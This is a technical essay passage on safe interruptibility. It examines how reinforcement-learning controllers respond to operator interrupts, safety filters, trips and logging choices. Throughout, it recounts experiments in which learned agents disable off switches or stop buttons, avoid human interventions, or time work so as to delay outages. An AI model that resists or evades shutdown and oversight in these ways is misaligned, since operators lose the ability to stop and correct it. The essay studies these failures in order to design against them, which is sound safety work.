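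A defender of the old rule could classify virtual Sarsa as off-policy, since during interrupts it estimates the value of the base policy from data generated by the interruptible policy. That fits the definition of "off-policy", but it makes the label depend on how the programmers handle overrides, so an engineer would still have to check where the next action comes from.

### The off switch and the whisky

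Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on two small grid tasks adapted from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch task, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point at every step. The direct route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interrupt holds the robot until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The robot can prevent this by first pressing a button, which takes a few extra steps, but its designers want it to leave the button alone.

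In the whisky task, the robot is on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points and can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, random moves replace its own moves 90 percent of the time, and it may take a very long time to reach the gold. Here the robot should foresee the overrides and walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2, which made learning easier but also made random moves less harmful. To compensate, they biased the random moves so that 80 percent lead away from the goal.

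Each of the four algorithms ran 15 times on each task, with 100 million steps per run, though an appendix to the paper gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. No algorithm behaved correctly in both tasks. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

The Q-learning agent drinks from the flask because it values the position after the flask as if it could then walk straight to the gold. It has stumbled many times, but it records the result of each stumble in its table under the random move that caused it. So the value of walking straight on stays high, and the flask adds 5 points.

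In the off-switch task, however, some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies, and the average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think the likely cause is their fixed learning rate of 0.1, which they used because learners with shrinking rates took extremely long to find out how bad an endless interruption is. Their explanation is plausible, since a fixed rate breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

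The four objectives also don't cover every algorithm. In another test, with 100 runs per algorithm, the learner had three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy exploited the override by mostly proposing the worst action, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, split its proposals almost evenly between the actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, the lowest score. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of its behaviour to future work. So overrides may change what a policy-gradient learner does without increasing its reward.

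### When indifference is the wrong response

The whisky stands for anything a controller does that damages its own ability to act, such as wearing down an industrial actuator.

Suppose a controller trains in a simulator that starts each long episode with a healthy pump. The controller can run the pump hard, for a reward of 10 an hour, or normally, for a reward of 9. One hour of hard running damages the drive for the rest of the episode. After that, nine out of ten commands for normal speed make the pump run slowly, which earns 4 an hour. The discount factor is 0.9.

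A Q-learner that records the speed the pump actually ran at will assume that normal speed is still available after the damage. Running normally forever is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, so the learner values an hour of hard running at 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 91. It values starting with a normal hour at 9 + 0.9 × 91 = 90.9, so it runs the pump hard. But a damaged pump actually earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 an hour, or 45 in total, so running it hard is worth only 10 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5. The controller gives up normal running, worth 90, to gain one point in the first hour, and collecting more data won't correct the mistake.

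The interlock example has a similar problem. The controllers that ignored the override kept proposing 90 percent, and the interlock had to act nine times out of ten. If the interlock is a protective function, each of those proposals is a demand on it. An indifferent controller has no incentive to trigger the interlock or to avoid triggering it.

Orseau and Armstrong left open the case of planned outages. They give the example of a robot that is out of action for an hour every night from 2 a.m., or that receives notice of an interruption at a set time. They want the robot not to resist the interruption, but also to arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm.

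For example, a plant may be three hours from an outage. A long batch takes four hours and earns 40, but an outage ruins it. Short batches take an hour and earn 8 each. A controller that ignores the outage compares 40 with 32 for four short batches, starts the long batch and loses it. A controller that accounts for the outage runs three short batches and earns 24. To make this possible, the designers must include the time left until the outage in the state. Otherwise the controller learns only that long batches sometimes fail, and it may avoid them all week.

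Training a controller to prepare for an outage can also teach it to delay it. If the maintenance crew waits for any running batch to finish, a controller that takes the outage into account may learn to start a long batch just beforehand, because this keeps the plant running. Such training is safe only if the controller cannot affect when the outage happens. Many plants could ensure this by fixing the schedule in advance, but the crew would then sometimes have to scrap a batch.

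### Action change or state transition?

Langlois and Everitt point out that one algorithm can behave well in both grid tasks if its designers treat the two events differently. If they record an override as a change of action, the log contains the executed action, and Q-learning ignores the override. If they record it as part of the plant's response, the log contains the proposed action, the override's effects appear in the next state and reward, and Q-learning takes the override into account.

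The pump controller needs the second kind of log, which records the command for normal speed instead of the speed the pump reached. With this log, the same Q-learning algorithm gives that command a value of only 45 once the drive has worn. As a result, running the pump hard has a value of 50.5 and running it normally has a value of 90, so the controller avoids running it hard. If the software logged operator takeovers the same way, Q-learning would converge to the int-optimal policy and learn to avoid operators.

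Designers therefore have to decide event by event. A reasonable test is whether the override is a lasting fact about the plant, such as wear on a drive, or comes from people supervising it. In Langlois and Everitt's main example of supervision, a person overrides a car during training but won't be there afterwards, so the car should not learn to rely on that person. A permanent interlock is harder to classify. If the controller takes it into account, it learns to propose 70 percent and earns 8, but it may also learn to avoid any region where a faulty sensor sets off the interlock.

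Recording an override as a state transition works only if the override depends solely on what the policy does in the current state. If a supervisor inspects the whole policy, their response in a given state may change as the policy changes, and no fixed set of transition probabilities can describe that.

Research on *safety filters*, which replace unsafe proposals automatically, mostly treats the filter as something to learn about. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record a filtered step. The learner can receive the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or two records of the same step, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action. They list 17 general-purpose methods that replace or adjust unsafe actions. Eleven of these learn from the proposed action, six of them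 with a penalty, and only two learn from the executed action. (The other four use a special algorithm, do not learn with the filter in place, or have no entry.)

In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, penalizing the controller for triggering the filter improved training. This makes sense if the filter is permanent and correct. But if the same software also handles manual takeovers, the penalty teaches the controller to avoid them.

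### Later theory on filters and shared plants

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Designers can treat such a filter as part of the plant, in which case the learner estimates the value of the actions it proposes. They can also treat it as the last stage of the policy, in which case the learner estimates values only for filtered actions and also filters the next action in its update. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, given mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same under both designs. For some algorithms that estimate the value of states instead of actions, the individual updates are also identical.

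This result is consistent with Langlois and Everitt's finding that behaviour depends on how designers classify the override, because both designs in the 2025 comparison take the filter into account. Q-learning with executed actions ignores the filter, since the maximum in its update runs over all actions, including those the filter would block. A learner whose update includes only actions the filter allows avoids this problem. The proof therefore shows that two ways of responding to a filter agree, but it doesn't compare either with ignoring the filter.

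Markgraf and colleagues also show that a learner can take a filter into account without learning to avoid it. If the filter limits a valve to 80 percent, proposals of 80, 85 and 100 percent all result in 80 and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor any of them. They call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction, so a proposal of 100 percent is penalized sixteen times as heavily as one of 85. The penalty reduces the learner's reliance on the filter, but it also changes the task the learner is solving.

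Off-policy learning offers less protection when several learned controllers share a plant. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that a learner may then also learn from interrupts to the others, and that Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't naturally extend to this case. Suppose one Q-learner runs a boiler and another runs a heat store. When an operator shuts the boiler down, the boiler's log can record the executed action, but the heat store's log records only its own controller's action and a tank cooling faster than usual. The second controller will treat the shutdown as part of how the plant behaves, even if the designers meant both controllers to ignore it.

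## Can a stop that always works meet the conditions of the proof?

A stop that always works can't meet the proof's conditions in some states of a plant, because Q-learning's guarantee requires the controller to keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the controller ignore some interrupts, at a rate that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. But a safety function has to work nearly every time from its first day in service.

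Suppose a trip closes a reactor's feed valve whenever the pressure passes a limit. To satisfy the proof, the controller would have to open the valve wider infinitely often when the pressure is above the limit, which engineers install the trip to prevent.

### How often a safety function may fail

If a protective system rarely has to act, engineers rate it by its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when needed. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails on average once in every hundred demands. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the target level is set by a hazard and risk analysis of the plant.

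Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists SIL 1 as a PFD of at least 0.01 and below 0.1, and SIL 2 as at least 0.001 and below 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter. Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less fall below the scale, and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* gives "sub-SIL" as the common name for them. The PFD bands apply to systems that face no more than one demand a year. For more frequent demands, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

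If an interrupt reaches the plant through the learned controller, this calculation must include the compliance probability θ. The controller ignores the interrupt with probability 1 − θ, and the stop then fails unless the base policy happens to choose a safe action. A safety engineer can't rely on that, so the PFD is effectively 1 − θ, before adding hardware faults such as corroded contacts and stuck valves. According to HSE, the integrity of a protective system depends heavily on finding and correcting dangerous failures, but testing and maintenance can't correct this one because it is a deliberate part of the design.

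### Five actions and 10,000 stops

In the simplest version of Orseau and Armstrong's square-root schedule, ε = 1/√n and θ = 1 − 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state. Suppose the state has five actions and the initiation function always signals an interrupt there.

Over the first 10,000 visits, the controller ignores 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√10,000 interrupts on average, or about 199. It learns little from most of these because it usually takes the action that already has the highest estimate. It explores on only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 of the visits, or about 10, and divides them among five actions. The schedule therefore guarantees each action only about two trials on average. More than a quarter of these trials come from the first ten visits, when the controller ignores half of all interrupts.

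Continuing from 10,000 visits to a million adds about 1,800 ignored stops and raises the guaranteed minimum from 2.0 to 2.9 trials. Over the same visits, the stop's chance of failure falls only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

| Level | PFD in low-demand mode | Visits needed under this schedule |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
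| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 100,000,000 |

The comparison is only an illustration, because a plant with one demand a year would need 10,000 years for 10,000 visits, and a plant with more frequent demands is measured by failures per hour. The schedule does no better on the hourly measure. With one stop an hour, the controller would still be ignoring stops at a rate of 0.01 per hour after 14 months. HSE allows designers to claim a failure rate no better than 0.00001 per hour for a control system that isn't safety-related, and the schedule would take more than a million years to reach even that rate.

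### Q-learning with a perfect stop

Orseau and Armstrong don't work out what Q-learning would learn in their two-state example if the stop always worked, but the answer follows from the update rule.

In that example, which has a discount factor of 0.5, action a earns 1 in both states and takes the plant from s₁ to s₂. Action b earns 0.9 in s₁ and keeps the plant there, but earns 0 in s₂, where interrupts force it. If θ is 1, every visit to s₂ ends in b. The controller then never carries out a in s₂, and Q-learning only updates entries for actions that the plant receives. The entry for a in s₂ therefore keeps its initial value, which the algorithm does not restrict.

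If the table starts at 0, the controller learns to avoid s₂. Staying in s₁ is worth 1.8, as before. Going to s₂ is worth 1 plus half the highest estimate in s₂. That total is 1.45 if the forced action b returns the plant to s₁ and 1 if b leaves it in s₂, both below 1.8. Q-learning therefore makes the same choice as ordinary Sarsa and loses the same 0.2 if the interrupts stop.

If the table starts at 2, the controller doesn't avoid s₂. The estimate for a in s₂ stays at 2, which happens to be its true uninterrupted value, so the estimates in s₁ also settle at their uninterrupted values. The controller proposes a in both states, as safe interruptibility requires, though it has no evidence about a in s₂. The threshold between the two behaviours is a starting value of 1.6.

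If the table's starting values are too high, a controller can even favor the state where it is stopped. Suppose action a in s₁ earned nothing. Going to s₂ would then be worth at most 1, even without interrupts, so the controller should stay in s₁. But with a starting value of 10, Q-learning would value the move at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and staying at 0.9 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.4, so the controller would keep going to s₂, where it is stopped every time.

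The starting value matters especially when engineers score a controller by penalties. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the original example doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes every reward zero or negative. No true value can then exceed a starting value of 0, so a controller that avoided s₂ under the old scoring goes there under the new one.

### Ignoring fewer stops

The square-root schedule is sufficient for the guarantee, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. The proof only requires the products ε × (1 − θ) to add up to infinity, so designers can reduce exploration more slowly and make the stop reliable sooner. For instance, if ε shrinks like 1/ln n, the chance of ignoring an interrupt can shrink like 1/n. The stop then fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at visit 10,000, and the controller ignores about 10 stops over the first 10,000 visits, compared with 199 under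 the square-root schedule. But over those visits, this schedule guarantees each action only about three quarters of a trial on average.

Such improvements have a limit. If the stop never imposes an action, the controller can try that action only by ignoring a stop, so infinitely many trials require infinitely many ignored stops. If the chance of ignoring the nth stop in a given state were 1/n², the controller would ignore fewer than two stops there on average, however long the plant ran. After the last ignored stop, it would learn nothing more about the actions that the stop never imposes in that state.

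The conflict is much milder where interrupts don't happen on every visit. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. If those failures are random, the controller keeps control on about 1,000 of 10,000 visits, even with θ = 1. With ε = 1/√n, each action then gets at least about four expected trials, twice as many as under the square-root schedule when every visit calls for a stop. If an automatic trip failed at random once in 1,000 demands, each action would get only 0.04 expected trials. Real trips also don't fail independently on each demand, since a stuck valve stays stuck until someone repairs it.

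Langlois and Everitt warn that an ε-greedy policy may not explore at all once something can modify its actions. In one of their tests, a controller chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. So that it experienced both, they built an environment that reversed its choice 10 percent of the time. A plant can't safely reverse its controller's choices like this at a pressure limit.

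Designers could also combine a software interrupt at the alarm limit, which the controller sometimes ignores, with an independent trip further out that it cannot ignore. The controller would then explore the region between the two limits. However, HSE expects designers to consider how failures of ordinary control systems raise the demand rate on protective ones. If each of the 199 ignored interrupts led to a demand on a trip with a PFD of 0.01, the trip would fail about twice. The states beyond the trip would also remain unexplored.

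### Simulators and old data

The controller could try the missing actions in a simulator instead. In *Enter the Matrix*, pressing the stop button disconnects the learner from the real robot and connects it to a virtual copy of its surroundings. A person then moves the real robot to safety while the learner keeps acting and learning in the copy. The stop can work every time because the learner can still explore in the simulator.

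Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small grid where a robot earned 10 points for each step in one cell and lost a point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person regularly pressed the button. With an ordinary button, the robot learned to walk over and disable it. With the virtual copy, it left the button alone and recorded 9,967 points, the same as without interrupts. The real robot had spent 263 of the 1,000 steps being moved away or returning.

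Software can copy a grid exactly, but a plant is harder to copy. Riedl and Harrison point out that a learner may come to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation, or seek it if the task is easier. They offer no formal proof. In the two-state example, a simulator that gave action a in s₂ a reward of 0.6 instead of 1 would make Q-learning avoid s₂. The plant would never produce the data to correct this error, because the stop prevents a in s₂ every time. Engineers may have good physical models of what happens beyond a trip point, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of those models.

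Old data can fill the same gap if the plant once ran without the stop, perhaps during commissioning or under a wider limit. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* suggests that *experience replay*, which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, could make up for some of the extra exploration that safe interruptibility needs. But replay can't supply data on actions that were never tried.

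In the two-state example, a single record of action a in s₂ is enough because its result never varies. If its reward instead varied around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 logged records would have a standard error of 0.1. Q-learning would wrongly avoid s₂ only if this average fell below a threshold, which is 0.8 or lower depending on where action a leads. The chance of that is at most about 2 percent. This guarantee is weaker than convergence with probability 1, and it no longer holds if the plant changes. But an engineer can calculate it before startup, and it doesn't require a stop that sometimes fails, so it is probably more useful for a real plant.

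### Leaving interrupted experience out

Another option is to remove interrupted experience from the learning data. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how this can bias the learner. Action b is worth γ/2 and action a is worth γ/3, so the learner should choose b. After a, the process sometimes reaches a state in which an interrupt always happens. If the software deletes every episode that contains an interrupt, the only episodes with a that remain are those that went well, and the estimate for a doubles to 2γ/3. The learner now prefers a, which leads to more interrupts. The bias can persist even if an interrupt happens in that state almost every time rather than always.

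Deleting only the interrupted steps and keeping the rest of each episode is safer. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* proves that this doesn't distort the remaining data, as long as whether an interrupt takes effect depends on the state and action, not on what happens next. But the proof also requires enough uninterrupted steps for the learner to keep exploring. If a stop always works in s₂, deleting the interrupted steps leaves no data about s₂, and both its entries keep their starting values.

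The designers could instead remove the interrupted states from the task and treat a trip as the end of a run. Q-learning's guarantee can then cover the rest of the plant, as long as the remaining states satisfy its conditions. This seems reasonable for a permanent trip, since nobody wants the controller to learn how to run the plant after it. But the designers then have to choose a value for reaching the trip. In the two-state example, the controller goes to s₂ if its value is above 1.6 and avoids it if the value is lower.

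## What happens when an interrupt changes the data the controller learns from?

The convergence proofs assume that an interrupt replaces the controller's action and does not change the rest of the recorded data. In a plant, an interrupt can also corrupt the recorded state, action, reward, next state or end-of-run flag, and the software may delete the record. A Q-learning controller can then learn to avoid interrupts even though its update rule is correct.

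### The wrong action in the log

Suppose a controller can run a unit at high load, for a reward of 1.0 per step, or at low load, for a reward of 0.8. Operators stop half of all high-load attempts, and a stopped step gives a reward of 0. No step affects later ones, so the discount factor doesn't matter.

If the log records the executed action, stopped steps count towards "stop". The entry for high load then includes only steps that ran at high load, so it stays at 1.0, and the controller prefers high load as it would without interrupts. If the log records the proposed action, each stopped step counts as a high-load step that earned nothing. When operators stop half the attempts, the entry settles at 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the controller switches to low load. If they stop a fraction p of the attempts, the entry settles at 1 − p, which falls below the 0.8 for low load once they stop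 more than 20 percent.

Langlois and Everitt record the executed action for Q-learning. Doing the same on a plant requires a signal from the last device between the controller and the process. The controller's own output is easy to log, but a relay or hand valve downstream may not send one.

An emergency stop that cuts the power may also match none of the controller's actions. If the only settings are high and low load, there is no entry for the stopped steps. A programmer might record them under low load as the nearest match. With 50 stopped steps and 50 real low-load steps, the entry for low load then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the controller undervalues low load even though nobody interrupted it.

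An extra entry for "off" keeps data from interrupts out of the other two entries, but Q-learning's maximum must skip it because the controller can't choose "off". Suppose engineers score the plant by cost, with −1 for every running step and 0 for every step without power. At a discount factor of 0.9, running forever is worth −10. If the maximum includes "off", Q-learning values a running step at −1, because the update treats switching off at the next step as an available choice.

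An interrupt can also occur partway through a control step. The ETA controller decides every 180 seconds, so a trip 60 seconds into a step leaves one minute of high load followed by two minutes at a standstill, which neither "high load" nor "stop" describes. Robots that execute short sequences of actions while computing the next ones have the same problem, so the learner in *SmoothRL* (2026) estimates the value of the blend of commands the robot actually executed, including any from a person. A plant log could likewise store the load minute by minute, though a table-based controller would need many more table entries to use it.

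Other recent work on robots that learn from human takeovers follows the same rule. In *BEE* (2026), the human's correction overrides the robot's action and is recorded in the data as the executed action. *OHP-RL* (2026) keeps both actions. The executed action goes into the ordinary value update, while the rejected proposal is used only in a separate comparison that steers the policy towards what the human preferred.

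Logging the executed action is still not enough if operators know something that the log doesn't contain. Suppose they stop half of the high-load attempts because they can hear a bearing failing, and those attempts would have earned only 0.2 if continued. Without interrupts, high load would earn 0.6 on average, less than low load. But the controller completes high-load steps only when the bearing is healthy, so its estimate stays at 1.0 and it prefers the worse setting. The proofs exclude this case because they let interrupts depend only on a state that the learner can see.

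Real operators probably break this condition often. *Q-OIL* (2026) points out that learning from interventions requires an accurate model of when and how people intervene. In its own model, which is based on data from real people, people respond to the robot's progress over a short period. A learner that receives only the latest sensor readings may lack information about that progress.

### A trip recorded as the end of a run

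Learning software usually divides experience into runs, or episodes. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between learners and simulated tasks, distinguishes two ways a run can end. In *termination*, the run ends because of the state reached, and the learner counts all later reward as zero. In *truncation*, time runs out although the task could have continued, and the learner uses its own estimate of the later reward. Updating one estimate with another in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

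Suppose a plant earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so that running forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A step that leads into a trip then has one of two targets:

Trip marked as termination: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Learner bootstraps: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

The trip carries no penalty, but the flag alone removes nine tenths of the step's value, even when every action in the log is correct.

Even infrequent trips can change the controller's behaviour. Suppose a cautious setting earns 0.9 per step and never trips, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 9 in total. The normal setting earns 1 but trips with probability p on each step. If trips count as termination, the normal setting loses its advantage when 1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 9 falls to 9, which happens at p = 1/81. If trips are more frequent than one in 81 steps, the controller switches to the cautious setting and gives up a tenth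 of its production. In the logging example, operators had to stop one attempt in five before the preference changed. The threshold is lower here because a termination flag removes all future reward, while an action error affects the reward of only one step.

When running steps are penalized instead of rewarded, the same flag makes trips attractive. With every running step scoring −1, the target is −1 when the learner treats the trip as termination and −10 when it bootstraps.

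Programmers could easily choose the wrong flag for a pressure trip, because the trip depends on the state reached and so fits Gymnasium's definition of termination. A better test for a supervisory interrupt is whether the plant would have kept earning reward if nobody had intervened. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) supports this with a small grid in which a robot could walk to either of two goals. A Q-learner that kept bootstrapping when the time limit cut off its runs learned the best policy for unlimited time, which was always to head for the more rewarding goal.

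A trip is harder to treat this way than a time limit. A time limit can end a run in any state, so the learner usually has data from other runs on what happens next. If a trip ends the run every time it reaches a particular state, the learner has no such data, and the target depends on the table's starting value, as it does with any stop that always works.

Some logs omit the outage. If the next record after a trip comes from the restarted plant eight hours later, software that treats the two records as consecutive will learn that the trip leads to a restart in one step. If the restarted plant has a value of 6 because it is still cold, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The controller then avoids trips only slightly, because the target reflects the cold start but not the eight lost hours.

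Engineers often add a penalty for a trip, which makes the flag's effect harder to isolate. *D'BEAST* (2026), a method for explaining the behaviour of learned driving controllers, separates the two effects. It replays a table's logged updates in their original order, with the same starting table and learning rates, and can either leave out the bad events or remove only their penalty and keep the flag. In the plant example, a penalty of 20 would lower the target for the step before a trip to −19. Removing the penalty would raise it to 1, still 9 below its value with bootstrapping. The replay is exact for the logged data, but it doesn't show how a controller trained without the penalty would have explored.

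### Interrupts as a teaching signal

These errors are all accidental, but some researchers deliberately change the data so that the learner will avoid interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward. The human's corrections don't need to be close to optimal, because the learner uses only the fact that someone stepped in.

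*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes an industrial version for electricity distribution networks. If a preview shows that the controller's action would violate a voltage limit, a human correction replaces it. The learner records both actions and assigns the rejected one a lower reward than the correction. The stated aim is to reduce the controller's dependence on human intervention.

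This is the reverse of safe interruptibility, but it is reasonable here because a voltage limit is part of the task. As with penalties for triggering a safety filter, it would be a poor choice if the data also included operator takeovers made for maintenance tests or out of caution.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that a controller can also learn to avoid interventions without learning the task. They study emergency stops, where a supervisor stops action a in state s with probability φ(s,a). A policy's intervention rate is the average of φ over the states and actions it visits. Many policies usually share the lowest possible rate, and Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two of these policies. If the supervisor stops every action except the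 best one, only the best policy has the lowest rate, so the difference is zero. But if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, very different policies share the lowest rate.

In the reactor example, operators took over only at 182 °C. A controller that runs at 175 °C avoids every takeover and earns 8 an hour. A cold reactor also avoids every takeover but earns nothing, so the difference in earnings is at least 8 an hour.

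Pronovost and colleagues observed such a failure in a simulated lander whose supervisor intervened when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. They prove that if some policy avoids all interventions, then in the limit RLIF behaves like a learner that has zero reward everywhere and acts as randomly as it can without being stopped. Their own method adds a pull towards an earlier policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, and it completed the landing. They assume that the true reward is unknown, but this is less of a problem on plants because engineers normally write one. A plant controller with a full reward plus a penalty for interrupts would therefore probably not leave its reactor cold, but it would still move away from any temperature that makes operators nervous enough to interrupt.

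Some methods also change how often the learner sees interrupted steps. *Res-HIL* (2026) draws half of every training batch from a separate store of demonstrations and human interventions, so that the rare corrections aren't lost among ordinary steps. If the records are correct, this affects how fast a table entry converges but not its final value. If the log contains errors, it could change the final value enough to alter the controller's choice. Suppose operators stop only 10 percent of high-load attempts and the log holds proposed actions. The entry for high load is then 0.9, and the controller still makes the right choice. If half of each batch consists of stopped attempts, the entry drops to 0.45 or less, and the controller switches to low load.

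### Interrupts to other controllers

As with the boiler and the heat store, interrupting one learned controller can change what another observes. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues illustrate this in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because Adam then never brakes, even on snow, although his brake pedal still works.

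Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't extend to this case because the best policy for each learner depends on what the others do, and there is often no guarantee that they will settle down at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with an optimum and look at single updates. A group of learners has *dynamic safe interruptibility* if two conditions hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

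1. Some sequence θₜ rises to 1 while the learners still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. P(next table | current tables, state, action, θ) = P(next table | current tables, state, action). In other words, once the state, the action and the current tables are known, θ has no further influence on the update.

The definition requires only that each update have the same distribution as it would without interrupts. It doesn't guarantee that the learners end up with good policies. Interrupts can still make some updates more frequent than others, and El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may push the group towards one stable outcome when several are possible.

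The first condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of learners grows. The proof counts only steps on which every learner explores and none gives way to an interrupt. If each learner has a 0.1 probability of exploring and a 0.1 probability of not giving way, one step in a hundred counts with a single learner, and one in a million with three.

The second condition holds or fails depending on what each learner observes. *Joint-action learners* observe every other learner's action and keep a value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule such as Q-learning. They need no information about interrupts because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the combined action, which they already observe. However, they need larger tables of values.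 If each of the four components in the ETA network had its own learner with three settings, every learner would need 81 entries per state instead of three.

*Independent learners* record only their own actions, and Q-learning is no longer sufficient for them. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two learners each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if the choices match. Interrupts force the first learner to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second learner currently prefers 0 and explores with probability 0.1. Without interrupts, the first learner's choice of 0 earns a reward 95 percent of the time. If θ is 0.9, it earns one only 9.5 percent of the time, because interrupts usually force the second learner to choose 1. (The proof uses a second learner that prefers 1, for which the chance falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.) The first learner's log contains no error,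 but its estimate for 0 now depends on how often someone interrupts the second learner.

### When deleting interrupted steps works

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore dynamic safe interruptibility to independent learners by deleting data, which they call *pruning*. At the end of every step, before any update, each learner receives a signal indicating whether an interrupt took effect anywhere in the group. If one did, all the learners discard that step. Pruning is sufficient if the learners explore enough and use a neutral rule.

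Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deleted histories still applies wherever the interrupt depends on how the step turned out, and not only on the state and action. If Θ is the interrupt flag for a step, x the state, a the combined action, r the reward and y the next state, pruning is harmless when

P(Θ | x, a, r, y) = P(Θ | x, a)

For example, suppose that raising the load from normal pressure leads to high pressure 20 percent of the time, and that an operator always interrupts at high pressure. If the software deletes only the step taken at high pressure, the learner can still estimate the 20 percent chance from the earlier steps. But if it deletes the step that led to high pressure, the remaining records show that raising the load never leads there. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes the second kind of deletion, since removing a whole episode also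 removes the steps that led to the interrupt. The post considers reweighting the remaining episodes to correct the bias, but warns that problems remain.

In a plant, the two kinds of deletion can differ by a single timestamp. If the software writes the interrupt flag at the end of each interval, a trip at the start of one step may mark the previous step. A trip partway through a step is worse because the pressure reached during that step triggered it, so the flag depends on the outcome even if the clocks agree exactly. The operators who hear a failing bearing also violate the condition, since the steps they interrupt are the ones that would have gone badly.

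Interrupts can also affect data after the flag has cleared. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, every learner observes the state of the whole system, so the heat store controller's data would show that a boiler is still warming up after a shutdown. A real heat store controller may observe only its own tank. It would discard the steps during the shutdown and then learn from an hour in which the boiler delivers less heat than usual, with nothing in its data to explain the drop.

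Pruning also discards a lot of data. If each of four controllers is interrupted on 10 percent of steps, independently of the others, the group loses 34 percent of its records. With ten controllers, it loses 65 percent.

### Frozen and simulated readings

Technicians who test or repair a sensor may hold its last reading, bypass it or feed in a substitute value. If they do this while an operator runs the unit by hand, the learner receives correctly recorded actions paired with false consequences. For example, if they hold a pressure reading at 10 bar, the log shows 10 bar after everything the operator does. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, every action at 10 bar then appears to be worth 10, including opening the feed valve fully, even if that would really cause a trip.

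*Enter the Matrix* deliberately gives the learner readings from a simulation during a stop, so that it never loses reward. When the person releases the button, the simulated robot is at its workplace, but the real one may be on the other side of the room. A learner that switched straight back would lose reward while the real robot returned to work. Riedl and Harrison therefore restore control in two phases. First, a copy of the learner, which no longer learns or explores, drives the real robot back to work while the original continues in the simulation. Once the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward ever observed, the software removes the copy and reconnects the original.

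Their experiments show why the phased return matters. The robot that learned to disable an ordinary button earned 9,945 points, while one that was interrupted only after training left the button alone and earned 5,655. With simulated readings but no phased return, the robot earned 9,758 points and never disabled the button. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and stopped deducting a point for each step away from work, this robot disabled it every time. With the phased return added, the robot left the button alone in both layouts.

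So the safety of the simpler scheme depended on the position of a button and a penalty of one point per step. The full scheme did better, but on a plant its rule for ending the simulation could keep the learner there for months. In a grid, the highest reward is fixed and the robot can earn it again at any time, whereas a heating network may have earned its highest reward in one cold hour when electricity was unusually expensive. Designers would need a looser rule, such as a return to normal operating temperatures, and Riedl and Harrison's argument does not cover reward lost after that point. Riedl and Harrison also assume that the learner can't detect or change the software that redirects its readings.

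### A state that looks like another

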